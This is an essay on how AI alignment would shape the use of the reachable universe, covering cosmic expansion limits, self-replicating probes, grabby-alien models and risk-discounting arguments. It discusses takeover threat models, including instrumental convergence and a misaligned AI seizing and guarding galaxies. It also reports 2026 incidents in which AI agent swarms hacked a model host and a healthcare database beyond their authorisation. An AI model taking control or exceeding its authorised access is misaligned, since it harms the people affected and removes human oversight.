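# What AI alignment decides about the cosmic future: expansion, value lock-in and trade with other civilisations

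## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Most discussion of it concerns the next few decades on Earth. A smaller literature is about how the goals of very capable AI would affect the rest of the universe. If a civilisation starting from Earth learns to travel between stars and then between galaxies, it could eventually use the matter and energy of billions of galaxies. Whoever directed its most capable machines at the outset might determine what those resources were used for.

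Two futures could begin on Earth, one run by an aligned superintelligence and the other by a misaligned one. In both, probes that build more probes spread outward and occupy the same galaxies after some billions of years. From a distance the two futures might look alike, with collectors around every star and machinery where there used to be planets. In the aligned future, the machinery might house people or their descendants, living lives that humans today would call good or would come to call good. In the misaligned future, it might make some object or run some calculation that nobody ever wanted in such quantity. The question is how much these two futures differ, and for how long.

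AI alignment may have an enormous and permanent effect on the cosmic future. This depends on assumptions about physics, aliens, how long values last and what is worth having, any one of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at almost every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. The case for expecting one to arrive quickly rests on AI doing research, including research on AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5 per cent for human research effort. The AI estimate combines two trends: the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling roughly tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models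 has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If those trends still hold when AI systems match the world's human researchers in total effort, AI would contribute 25 times as much as humans a year later, and about 600 times as much a year after that.

The paper concludes that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and it lists a race for resources beyond Earth among the consequences. This is an extrapolation. By the paper's estimate, the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as power supply, and progress would speed up less in fields that have to wait for slow or costly experiments. But if the conclusion is roughly right, the means of leaving the solar system could follow soon after the first superintelligence, which is why that system's goals might matter so far away.

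An aligned AI pursues either what its makers would want or what humanity would want on reflection, and the two can differ greatly. If a system is aligned with a dozen makers, the galaxies will be used for whatever those dozen people care about. The aligned superintelligence in the comparison above pursues what humanity would want on reflection.

A misaligned AI is one that gains lasting control and pursues goals nobody meant to give it. A chatbot that lies to a customer has gone wrong, but it doesn't meet this definition because it has gained no lasting control. An AI that happened to do what humanity wanted, without being steered there, would count as aligned by luck. The definition leaves open how bad the unintended goals are, because defining them as worthless would assume the answer. They might include most of what people care about, or they might have nothing to do with people at all.

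Alignment also differs from human control. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) quotes a warning from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People living under such a system would get what they wanted but would no longer be in charge, and whether that was a loss would depend on how much they wanted to be in charge.

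The controller of a region of space is whoever's values determine the use of its resources. If an AI is aligned, the controller is the person or group whose wishes it serves, even if the AI does all the work and most of the thinking. A misaligned AI is itself the controller. Aliens could control any region they reach first and hold.

The phrase "what humanity would want on reflection" is usually spelled out as coherent extrapolated volition, a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced for what a group would want if it knew more, thought faster and had reflected longer together. For example, a patient may ask for a drug without knowing that it will harm her. In the extended sense, she wants to get well, and a good doctor acts on that. Applying the idea to a whole species is much harder, because people might go on disagreeing however long they reflected, and the result could depend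 on who belongs to the group or on the order in which its members learned things. Nobody knows how to compute humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Writers on the subject mostly use the term as a stand-in for the best answer humanity could reach about its own wishes.

Decision theory is the study of how to choose rationally, and the difference between two of its theories matters when civilisations are too far apart to exchange signals. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. Suppose a householder is deciding whether to water her lawn during a drought. Her few hundred litres make no measurable difference to the reservoir, so on the causal view she has almost no reason to hold back. But ten thousand households much like hers face the same choice that evening, with the same information and temptations.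 Her decision to water is therefore evidence that many of them are deciding the same and that the reservoir will be low in the morning. On the evidential view, she should take this into account, even though her choice has no effect on theirs. Philosophers have argued over the two theories for decades without settling the matter.

### Extinction, takeover and misuse

People who warn of "losing the future" to AI often run together outcomes that have little in common beyond being bad.

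Humanity could die out and leave nothing behind that would spread to other stars. An engineered pandemic might cause this, and so might an AI that killed everyone and then broke down or had no reason to leave the solar system. The galaxies would stay as they are until another civilisation reached them, if one ever did.

A misaligned AI could instead take control and expand in humanity's place. Whether it killed the people it displaced would matter enormously to them but would hardly change what happened to the galaxies, since the AI could keep eight billion humans comfortable on Earth and still use everything else for its own purposes. Even if humans survived, it would occupy space that another civilisation could otherwise have settled. This is the main difference between a takeover and human extinction without one.

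Humans could also keep control of AI and use it badly. The AI would work as its makers intended, but it might serve a dictator, or a public that never asked whether the digital minds working for it can suffer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the first case "human takeover" and lists it separately from takeover by AI. The paper argues that some decisions must be made before an aligned superintelligence exists to consult, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. It therefore rejects a view it finds common among people who expect superintelligence, that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses its power, or alignment succeeds and the aligned AI solves every remaining problem. That view leaves little room for misuse.

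Altman made a similar distinction between two dangers in September 2026. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports them as loss of control over alignment and concentration of power. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives the fuller wording, that humans might lose control of the future to AI or that power might concentrate in a single person or company.

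Incidents in 2026 prompted such warnings. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, acted more than once outside what their operators had authorised. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (2026) describes another swarm that hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standard for staying within scope and authorisation, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026). None of these systems gained lasting control, but Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, still called for slower gains in capability. In *We Must Pace the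 Frontier* (2026), he cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors. In November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the slowdown Anthropic offered absurdly small, since one of its promises was to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

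### Counting what is at stake

One can write the difference between two futures as a product:

*stakes = resources within reach × difference in value per unit of resource × how long the difference lasts*

Two corrections follow, for what others would have done with the same resources and for what trade would recover.

The resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth would eventually hold. The expansion of space sets an outer limit on them, and neighbouring civilisations may set a closer one. The difference in value per unit is how much better, by some standard, one controller would use a given star than another would. The duration runs until the two futures come to resemble each other, for instance because one controller's values drift towards the other's, or until there is nothing left to use. The correction for others counts the value that another civilisation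 would create in the region if Earth were empty. The correction for trade accounts for bargains in which controllers with different goals each provide a little of what the other wants, which narrows the gap between them.

Because the terms multiply, one tiny term can cancel large ones. Someone who is convinced that all advanced civilisations drift to the same values within a million years can accept that there are many galaxies and that the AI's first goals are worthless, and still hold that little depends on alignment, because stars will shine for far longer than a million years. But multiplying the terms assumes that a controller uses its resources at a steady rate. If it used up everything it held in the first million years, the effect of its first goals would be permanent, whatever its values became later.

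Correcting for other civilisations changes the loss from extinction but not the loss from an AI takeover. Let *a*, *m* and *o* be the value per unit of resource under an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and other civilisations. Let *r*, the recovered share, be the fraction of the resources humanity would have used that would go to others if humanity never expanded. The loss per unit from extinction is then *a* − *r* × *o*, because others use part of the region. The loss per unit from a takeover is *a* − *m*, which doesn't depend on *r* because the AI has already filled the space. So a takeover is worse than extinction whenever *m* is smaller than *r* × *o*.

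In an invented example, the aligned future scores 100, and other civilisations would reach half of the region and do 40 per cent as well with that half.

| Outcome | Who holds the region | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, nothing expands | Others hold half, the rest stays empty | 20 | 80 |
| Misaligned AI expands, goals worthless | The AI | 0 | 100 |
| Humans keep control and use it badly | Humans | 30 | 70 |

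On these numbers takeover is the worst of the three, but it takes little to change the order. If trade closed a quarter of the gap between the misaligned AI and the aligned one, the loss from a takeover would fall to 75 and extinction would be worse. If no aliens ever came, extinction would also score 0 and tie with takeover. A misaligned AI whose goals had even a little worth would then be a smaller loss than extinction. Scores could also fall below zero, because a controller, human or AI, that filled its galaxies with suffering would do worse than one that left them empty.

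The product leaves out how likely each outcome is and how much anyone could change those odds. A person might think the stakes are immense but the chance of influencing them is negligible.

### Whose standard of value

The scores in this accounting reflect the judgement of the evaluator, the person comparing the futures, and not the controller's opinion. A misaligned AI would presumably give the highest score to the universe it had made.

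Some differences in what people value affect their estimates of the stakes more than any dispute about the facts does. A utilitarian who adds up the happiness of every mind values the billionth flourishing galaxy as much as the first, so for her nearly everything at stake lies far from Earth. Someone else may feel that one galaxy full of good lives is almost as good as any outcome could be, and that more galaxies like it add next to nothing. The two could agree on the number of galaxies, on the aliens and on what the AI would do, and their estimates of the stakes could still differ by a factor of a billion.

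Other standards change which outcome looks worst. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will ask first whether a takeover would kill them, which makes little difference to a total summed over galaxies. Someone who gives most weight to preventing suffering may prefer an empty universe to a crowded one, even under human control. And some people value human control for its own sake. In its essay, as The Free Press Journal summarises it, OpenAI concludes that it would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control to get it. By that standard, a universe run well by a benevolent AI would still be flawed if humans couldn't control the AI, though a utilitarian who counts only happiness might not object.

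## How much of the universe could be reached

The expansion of space has already put most of the galaxies that astronomers can see beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth now, even light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the region still within reach the "affectable universe". It sets the upper limit on the resources at stake.

### Why expanding space limits reach

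Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group. Beyond it, the space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and a group twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The expansion is accelerating. On the standard cosmological model, distances between groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

On a map that stretches along with space, every galaxy keeps its place. Light always moves through the space around it at the same speed, so as the map stretches, a beam crosses less of it in a given time. If all distances doubled in each period, a beam that crossed one unit of the map in the first period would cross half a unit in the second and a quarter in the third. The total would approach two units but never exceed it, so the beam would never arrive at a galaxy three units away.

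The same sum can take the form of an integral:

*reach = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future*

Here *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the size of space at time *t* relative to its size today. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, the integral would be 17.3 billion light years. Ord gets 16.5 billion, because space is currently expanding at a faster proportional rate than it will in the long run. The horizon distances in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply almost the same radius, 16.7 billion. Ord estimates that the affectable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5 per cent of the ones now in view.

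This limit depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, behaving roughly as the standard cosmological model assumes. Measurements so far agree with the model to within about 10 per cent, and a small departure from it could still leave a finite number of galaxies within reach. But if the acceleration eventually stopped, the limit might disappear, and AI alignment could affect far more of the universe.

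A ship that travels at a constant fraction of light speed can cover that fraction of the distance light can, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. At 10 per cent of light speed, a civilisation could reach a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. Below about 0.2 per cent, it might never escape the Milky Way's gravity.

### Sending the probes

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask what known physics allows, since nobody has built a machine that could reach another star, let alone another galaxy. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform.

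In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, each probe carries a small replicator that lands on an asteroid or planet in the target galaxy, gathers energy and raw material, and builds more probes. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak and that the data for an AI and its blueprints would add only a few grams. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a detailed design from 1980.

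The energy for the launch comes from the Sun. Automated factories on Mercury start with a square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and put more collectors into orbit, which speeds up the mining. If each round of mining and building takes five years, the factories use up the whole planet in about 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four. Electromagnetic launchers then fire the probes directly at their target galaxies, with no need to stop at nearby ones.

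Braking is harder, because a probe has to carry the fuel for it, and the mass of fuel grows exponentially with speed. A fission rocket that stops a 30-gram replicator from half of light speed weighs about 31 tonnes at the start of braking. To stop it from 80 per cent, the rocket would need to weigh 32 million tonnes. So Armstrong and Sandberg pair each speed with a different rocket:

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Probe mass | Distance reached (billion light years) | Bright galaxies reached | Sun's output needed for launch |
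|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The launch times allow for losses in the collectors and launchers, and for spare probes. With 500-tonne replicators, the launch times rise to between 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. The galaxy counts include only bright galaxies, which is partly why even the highest is well below Ord's 20 billion.

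These distances also assume that probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. By Ord's method, a probe that made stops along the way and accelerated back to half of light speed after each one would reach about 8 billion light years, twice as far as one that coasted. On arrival, a replicator would build its own solar collectors and send probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations of probes could settle almost every star within reach. Most probes would arrive while stars were still burning, since within 30 billion years a probe moving at a constant speed gets to half of the galaxies it can ever reach.

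Armstrong and Sandberg regard rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of dust, and by the same formula ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They concede that this would make it difficult to travel beyond the Local Group, though slower or better shielded probes might still get through. The exact counts of reachable galaxies are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that one star supplies far more energy than the launch requires.

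### Stars and possible lives

How many people these resources could support depends mainly on what counts as a person. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes two estimates for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Local Group, which it assumes contains about 10¹³ stars. One assumes that each star supports ten billion biological humans, which would allow 10²³ people to live there at once.

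The second estimate assumes that computers can run human minds. Bostrom supposes that machinery built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ a second. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10²⁹ possible lives. On the biological estimate, the loss would be over ten trillion lives a second.

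In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extends the count to all the stars that probes might reach, about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. He arrives at roughly 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The biological total follows if a tenth of 10²⁰ stars have a planet that supports a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century. The digital total is 10²³ times as large, but it depends on computer programs being able to be conscious. Both totals count possible lives, and *Astronomical Waste* assumes that such lives would be worth living.

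It's also unclear how much of the matter a civilisation could use. Ord points out that about 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. But stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could harness this energy would have far more than one relying on starlight.

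### Delay against loss

Bostrom argues that anyone trying to maximise the total number of worthwhile lives should put caution ahead of speed, even at a loss of 10²⁹ lives for each second of delay, because delay loses only a small fraction of what a permanent failure would.

Ord calculates that the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or roughly three galaxies. Waiting a thousand years would put one part in five million, or about 3,000 galaxies, out of reach. If leaving at once added one percentage point to the risk of losing everything, the expected loss from that added risk would be 50,000 times the loss from waiting. So a thousand-year wait would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than 0.00002 percentage points. If a ten-year pause in AI development delayed departure by ten years, it would put about 30 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach.

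The delay would have to last about 50 million years to matter as much as that one percentage point. Bostrom's own estimate is over 10 million years, based on galaxies lasting billions of years. A billion-year delay would put about a fifth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Shorter delays could also lose many galaxies if another civilisation were already on its way to them.

The comparison applies only to a delay that reduces the risk. A pause that let a more reckless developer catch up might increase the risk, and the galaxies would then be lost for no gain in safety. The comparison also assumes that people who might one day exist count as much as people who already do. Bostrom accepts that someone who cares mainly about people already alive has to weigh safety against speed, because many of them will die of old age during a long wait.

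### Which goals give an AI reason to expand

Almost any goal would give a misaligned AI a reason to take these galaxies. An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and one whose goal was human flourishing could support more people. Matter and energy are useful for so many different purposes that an AI might seek them whatever its ultimate goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

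Armstrong and Sandberg describe further motives for expansion that don't depend on wanting to use the galaxies. A civilisation might spread out to survive a disaster at home, or send probes ahead to stop dissident groups from escaping or to keep resources away from a future enemy. Because the launch takes so few resources, a single group within a large civilisation might be able to carry it out alone. A civilisation therefore stays at home only if every group with the means to leave chooses not to, or if somebody stops the ones that try. This argument is weaker for a single AI in complete control, which needs nobody's agreement to stay where it is.

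An AI whose only aim is to keep one stone tower standing needs almost nothing to do this, so the argument about digits of pi doesn't apply. But it can never be certain that the tower is safe. An asteroid might hit it, or a rival AI or an alien fleet might arrive in a billion years. If the AI wants to make the tower's survival as likely as possible, it has some reason to guard every galaxy from which a threat could come. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that such guards could go unnoticed indefinitely and leave the stars alone. The galaxies would then stay empty, but nobody else could use them, so the result might be nearly as bad for everyone else as if the AI had consumed everything.

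That conclusion depends on how the AI treats very small risks. If a 99.9 per cent chance of the tower surviving is enough for it, it may never leave the solar system. It might also judge that sending out billions of self-copying probes is riskier than staying, since a copying error could turn one into a rival. Easily satisfied goals therefore give an AI less reason to expand, and many may give it none.

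An AI that cares only about the near future has even less reason to send probes to other galaxies. If it wanted to produce as much of something as possible over the next hundred years, it would have a motive to take apart Mercury to build solar collectors, because they would return the energy used to build them within decades. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so nothing the AI sent there could arrive within the hundred years. Such an AI might take over the solar system, kill everyone and never launch an intergalactic probe. The outcome for distant galaxies would then be the same as if humans had gone extinct without an AI takeover.

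This exception might not last. A short-sighted AI could build successors with longer horizons, deliberately or by mistake. If several AIs shared power and only one was patient, it would have a reason to launch, and the others might not bother to stop it. The distant galaxies would then go to the patient AI, however unusual its goals were.

An aligned AI might take less of the universe than a misaligned one. Ord suggests that a civilisation that set out to bring life to a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship if it found life already there. On reflection, humanity might leave whole galaxies untouched. An AI that cared only about digits of pi would have no such reason to hold back.

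### If the future is likely to be short

Large resources matter only if someone survives long enough to use them. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that people who think extinction risk is high should expect a short future, and that this undermines the case for treating that risk as overwhelmingly important.

His simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives:

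*value of the world = v(1 − r) / r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1 per cent, it comes to almost a thousand centuries' worth. Eliminating this century's risk adds only one century's value, *v*, whatever *r* is, because the risk returns in the next century.

Growth raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad also tries a version in which the *N*th century is worth *N*² times as much as the present one, as might happen if civilisation kept spreading. With a 20 per cent risk per century, cutting this century's danger by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries, which is large but not astronomical. The comparison between delay and loss also fails, because it assumed that a civilisation that avoids the immediate danger will go on to collect its galaxies.

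But the risk may fall. Ord compares independent settlements to the members of a species, which can survive the death of any one member. If each of ten settlements had an independent 20 per cent chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. A fall that large changes Thorstad's result. In his model, cutting today's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 per cent, but only three centuries if the dangerous period lasts twenty.

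Thorstad doubts that space settlement would bring the risk down so far. Distance protects against asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimate these are a tiny part of the danger, with about a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe this century. The pessimists Thorstad is answering consider engineered pandemics and misaligned AI the larger threats. A pathogen would struggle to cross between stars, but a misaligned AI could build probes and follow the settlers, or might already be running their ships. Distance is therefore poor protection against the danger that matters most for alignment. Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that stable institutions, perhaps with an aligned AI's help, might reduce the risk sooner.

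If the risk stayed high, the advice to wait would also change. Probes that left within decades, as Armstrong and Sandberg think possible, would escape many later disasters on Earth. But they would also carry whatever goals their makers had given them, including any mistakes in those goals.

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, raises a related problem in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. An act today might make a large difference at first, for instance by preventing an AI takeover, and a later event might cancel it. Humanity might die out anyway, or a second AI might take over a thousand years later. Meanwhile, a civilisation that spreads at a constant speed fills a growing sphere, so its resources increase only with the cube of time. If the yearly chance of a cancelling event is a constant *q*, the probability that the early difference survives falls exponentially, which eventually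 outweighs any cubic growth. Added up over all time, the expected difference is proportional to:

*∫ t³ e^(−qt) dt = 6 / q⁴*

Halving *q* therefore makes the total sixteen times as large. The product inside the integral peaks at *t* = 3/*q*. If *q*, the yearly chance of a cancelling event, is one in a million, the peak comes after three million years, when probes travelling close to light speed would only just have passed Andromeda. The billions of galaxies farther away would add very little to the total unless *q* were closer to one in a billion.

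As with Thorstad's model, one can reply that the rate needn't stay constant. Once a civilisation occupies many galaxies, a disaster in one of them cancels only part of the difference. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut the groups of galaxies off from one another, so no disaster could spread between them. But a civilisation has to survive the earlier, riskier period to benefit from this.

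Uncertainty about *q* also raises the expected total. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that the yearly chance is one in a million but give a 1 per cent chance to its being one in a billion. Because of the fourth power, that small doubt makes the expected total billions of times larger. A far smaller doubt, such as one in a million, could also dominate the sum, and many people wouldn't want to base a policy on a chance that remote. Tarsney's conclusion is therefore mixed. The far future still dominates for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it does so only because of very small probabilities of enormous gains.

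## How near other expanding civilisations may be

A civilisation from Earth could use the 20 billion galaxies of the affectable universe only if nobody else took them first. An expanding civilisation spreads at a sizeable fraction of light speed, keeps what it takes, and would have to stop where it met another. The economist Robin Hanson calls these civilisations "grabby". Astronomers have never seen one. Estimates of the distance to the nearest range from a few hundred million light years to farther than any probe could travel. The amount of matter that depends on AI alignment is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000.

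These estimates rest mostly on dates: when life began on Earth, when humans appeared, and how long the planet will stay habitable.

### Hard steps

Evolution took about four billion years to produce intelligent life on Earth. In about another billion years, the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) explains that it is puzzling for these two timescales to be so close, because different processes drive the evolution of life and the ageing of stars.

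In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life usually takes much longer to evolve than its star will last, and is therefore very rare. If evolution typically needed far less time than the Sun allows, we would expect humans to have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically needs far more, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do mostly produce it late. Observers can exist only on those few planets, so most of them would find that they had evolved late, as humans did. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out Carter's argument before criticising it.

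Carter attributed the slow evolution of intelligent observers to a few "hard steps". Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, counts a step as hard if intelligent observers could not evolve without it and it is unlikely to happen in the time available. Popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans.

Suppose that a step happens at random and takes *a* years on average. The chance of its happening within a much shorter time *T* is about *T*/*a*. If there are *n* such steps, and each can begin only after the one before, the chance of finishing them all in time is about:

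*chance ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)*

Doubling the available time doubles the chance of completing one hard step, but multiplies the chance of completing six by 64. Biologists have used the same mathematics since 1953 to describe cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell.

The formula also implies that hard steps tend to be evenly spaced on the planets that complete them, however much they differ in difficulty. A step that would normally take a trillion years and one that would normally take a quadrillion both had to happen within the same few billion years on those planets.

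### Why humans seem early

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance of producing one. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small stars that burn slowly.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) combines the hard-steps formula with estimates of when stars form and how long they last, to rank today's date among the dates at which advanced life should arise. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today falls in the earliest 1 per cent of those dates under nearly all the paper's other assumptions. With six hard steps, it falls in the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stays habitable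 for more than ten billion years.

Small stars may be poor hosts for advanced life, because their planets may be hit by violent flares or keep one face permanently towards the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that such problems rule out small stars only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Most of these problems might not matter on a planet covered by ocean, for instance.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humans appeared early because there is a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, anyone who finds themselves in empty space must have appeared before that happens. Humans would be early compared with the lifetimes of stars, but not compared with this deadline.

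### The grabby aliens model

In Hanson and colleagues' model, a grabby civilisation spreads in every direction at a fixed speed *s* and visibly changes the space it holds. It never dies out by itself. Before any such civilisation arrives, the chance that one has arisen in a given galaxy-sized region by time *t* after the Big Bang is:

*(t/k)ⁿ*

Here *n* is the effective number of hard steps and *k* is a timescale. Civilisations are rarer when *k* is larger. No new grabby civilisation can begin in a region that another has already expanded into. The model has three unknowns, *n*, *k* and *s*, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from a different fact.

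They estimate *n* from the even spacing of hard steps. Earth was habitable for about 0.4 billion years before life appeared, and it has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life. If *e* hard steps have happened in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, each of these intervals should last about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. The 1.1-billion-year interval gives about 4 steps, and the 0.4-billion-year interval gives about 12. After allowing for the difference between a planet and a galaxy, among other things, they take 6 as a cautious middle value for *n* and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

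Hanson and colleagues estimate *k* from the present date. Humans might start a grabby civilisation within the next ten million years or so, and the researchers see no reason to think that this would be unusually early or late. So they treat today as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. If *k* were much larger, nearly all of those dates would lie far in the future. The argument holds even if humans never expand. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high one could jump, which one can do without jumping.

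The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand comes from the fact that astronomers see none. In the model, they already hold a third to a half of space at the typical date when a new one begins, and most of the regions in view would look far larger than the full Moon. Suppose that one started a billion light years away. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light takes a billion years to reach Earth. At half of light speed, its frontier takes two billion, so people on Earth could see it coming for a billion years. At 99 per cent of light speed, the frontier arrives only 10 million years after the light. A young civilisation would therefore probably see others if they expand slowly but not if they expand fast, because a fast frontier has already taken almost all the space that its light has reached. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below a third of light speed fit the lack of sightings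 badly, and conclude that grabby civilisations spread at more than half of light speed.

Given all three estimates, the model implies that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humans expanded, their descendants would meet another such civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The exact time before a civilisation meets another depends on the inputs. In simulations with six hard steps and expansion at half of light speed, the middle half of civilisations waited between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years. With twelve steps and three quarters of light speed, they waited between 0.2 and 0.9 billion years. With more hard steps, civilisations start closer together in time and each has less room.

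The simple power law is least accurate if humans are among the first grabby civilisations to arise. Humans would also get the most galaxies in that case, so the upper end of the range is less reliable than the lower end. The model also assumes that some civilisations expand steadily for billions of years. Hanson and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that species and cultures on Earth have spread into empty territory whenever they could. They add that even if most civilisations stay at home, a few that expand would be enough, because the others leave the space open to them.

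### Where the borders would fall

Nate Soares, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion with a rougher argument in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). He argues that if intelligent life evolves easily, expansionist aliens will soon take everything, so new species can appear only early in the universe's history. Humans do seem early, though intelligent life might have evolved on Earth about 100 million years sooner if dinosaurs hadn't been in the way.

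That possible delay limits how close aliens can be. If intelligent life were common enough to have arisen within 100 million light years, some of it would have had time to get here. Soares therefore expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. He puts the region at stake for humanity at a radius of about 250 million light years, but doesn't derive that number. Although he hadn't read the grabby aliens paper, he credits Hanson with many of the ideas, so his argument isn't independent support for the model.

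No published source compares these regions with the whole affectable universe, so the comparison here is calculated from their sizes. Ord gives the affectable universe a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Soares's region, with a radius of 0.25 billion light years, is (0.25/16.5)³ of that volume, or about 3.5 millionths, and contains about 70,000 galaxies at Ord's density. In the table, every region is assumed to be a ball, and the counts from Hanson and colleagues are converted using their own figure for the density of galaxies.

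| Estimate | Radius of the human region (light years) | Share of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues, low end | 230 million | 0.0003% |
| Soares | 250 million | 0.00035% |
| Hanson and colleagues, high end | 1.5 billion | 0.08% |
| No neighbours | 16.5 billion | 100% |

The position of the border between two civilisations depends on when each started expanding and how fast it travels. If they start at the same time and expand at the same speed, they meet halfway, along a flat plane between their home galaxies. A civilisation with neighbours on all sides is enclosed by these planes, in a region whose radius is roughly half the distance to the neighbours. If one civilisation starts later than the other, the border lies closer to it and curves around it.

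These rules make it possible to calculate how much territory humanity would lose by delaying its expansion. Suppose that humanity's neighbours are 500 million light years away on every side, and that everyone would otherwise start at the same time and expand at close to light speed. If humanity leaves a year late, each neighbour covers one extra light year first. The two sides then split the remaining distance, so each border moves half a light year towards Earth. The radius of humanity's region shrinks by one part in 500 million, and its volume by three times that fraction, or about 6 parts per billion.

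This is 30 times the share that the expansion of space puts out of reach each year, but it applies to a far smaller region. At this rate, humanity would lose one galaxy about every 2,400 years. A delay of about 1.7 million years would lose as much as one percentage point of risk, compared with about 50 million years if there were no neighbours.

Speed matters much more than the starting date. If the neighbours travelled twice as fast as humanity's probes, the borders would fall a third of the way to them instead of halfway, and humanity would lose 70 per cent of the region it would otherwise hold. Spending a few decades on designing faster probes could easily gain more territory than the delay would lose.

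### Reasons to expect no neighbours

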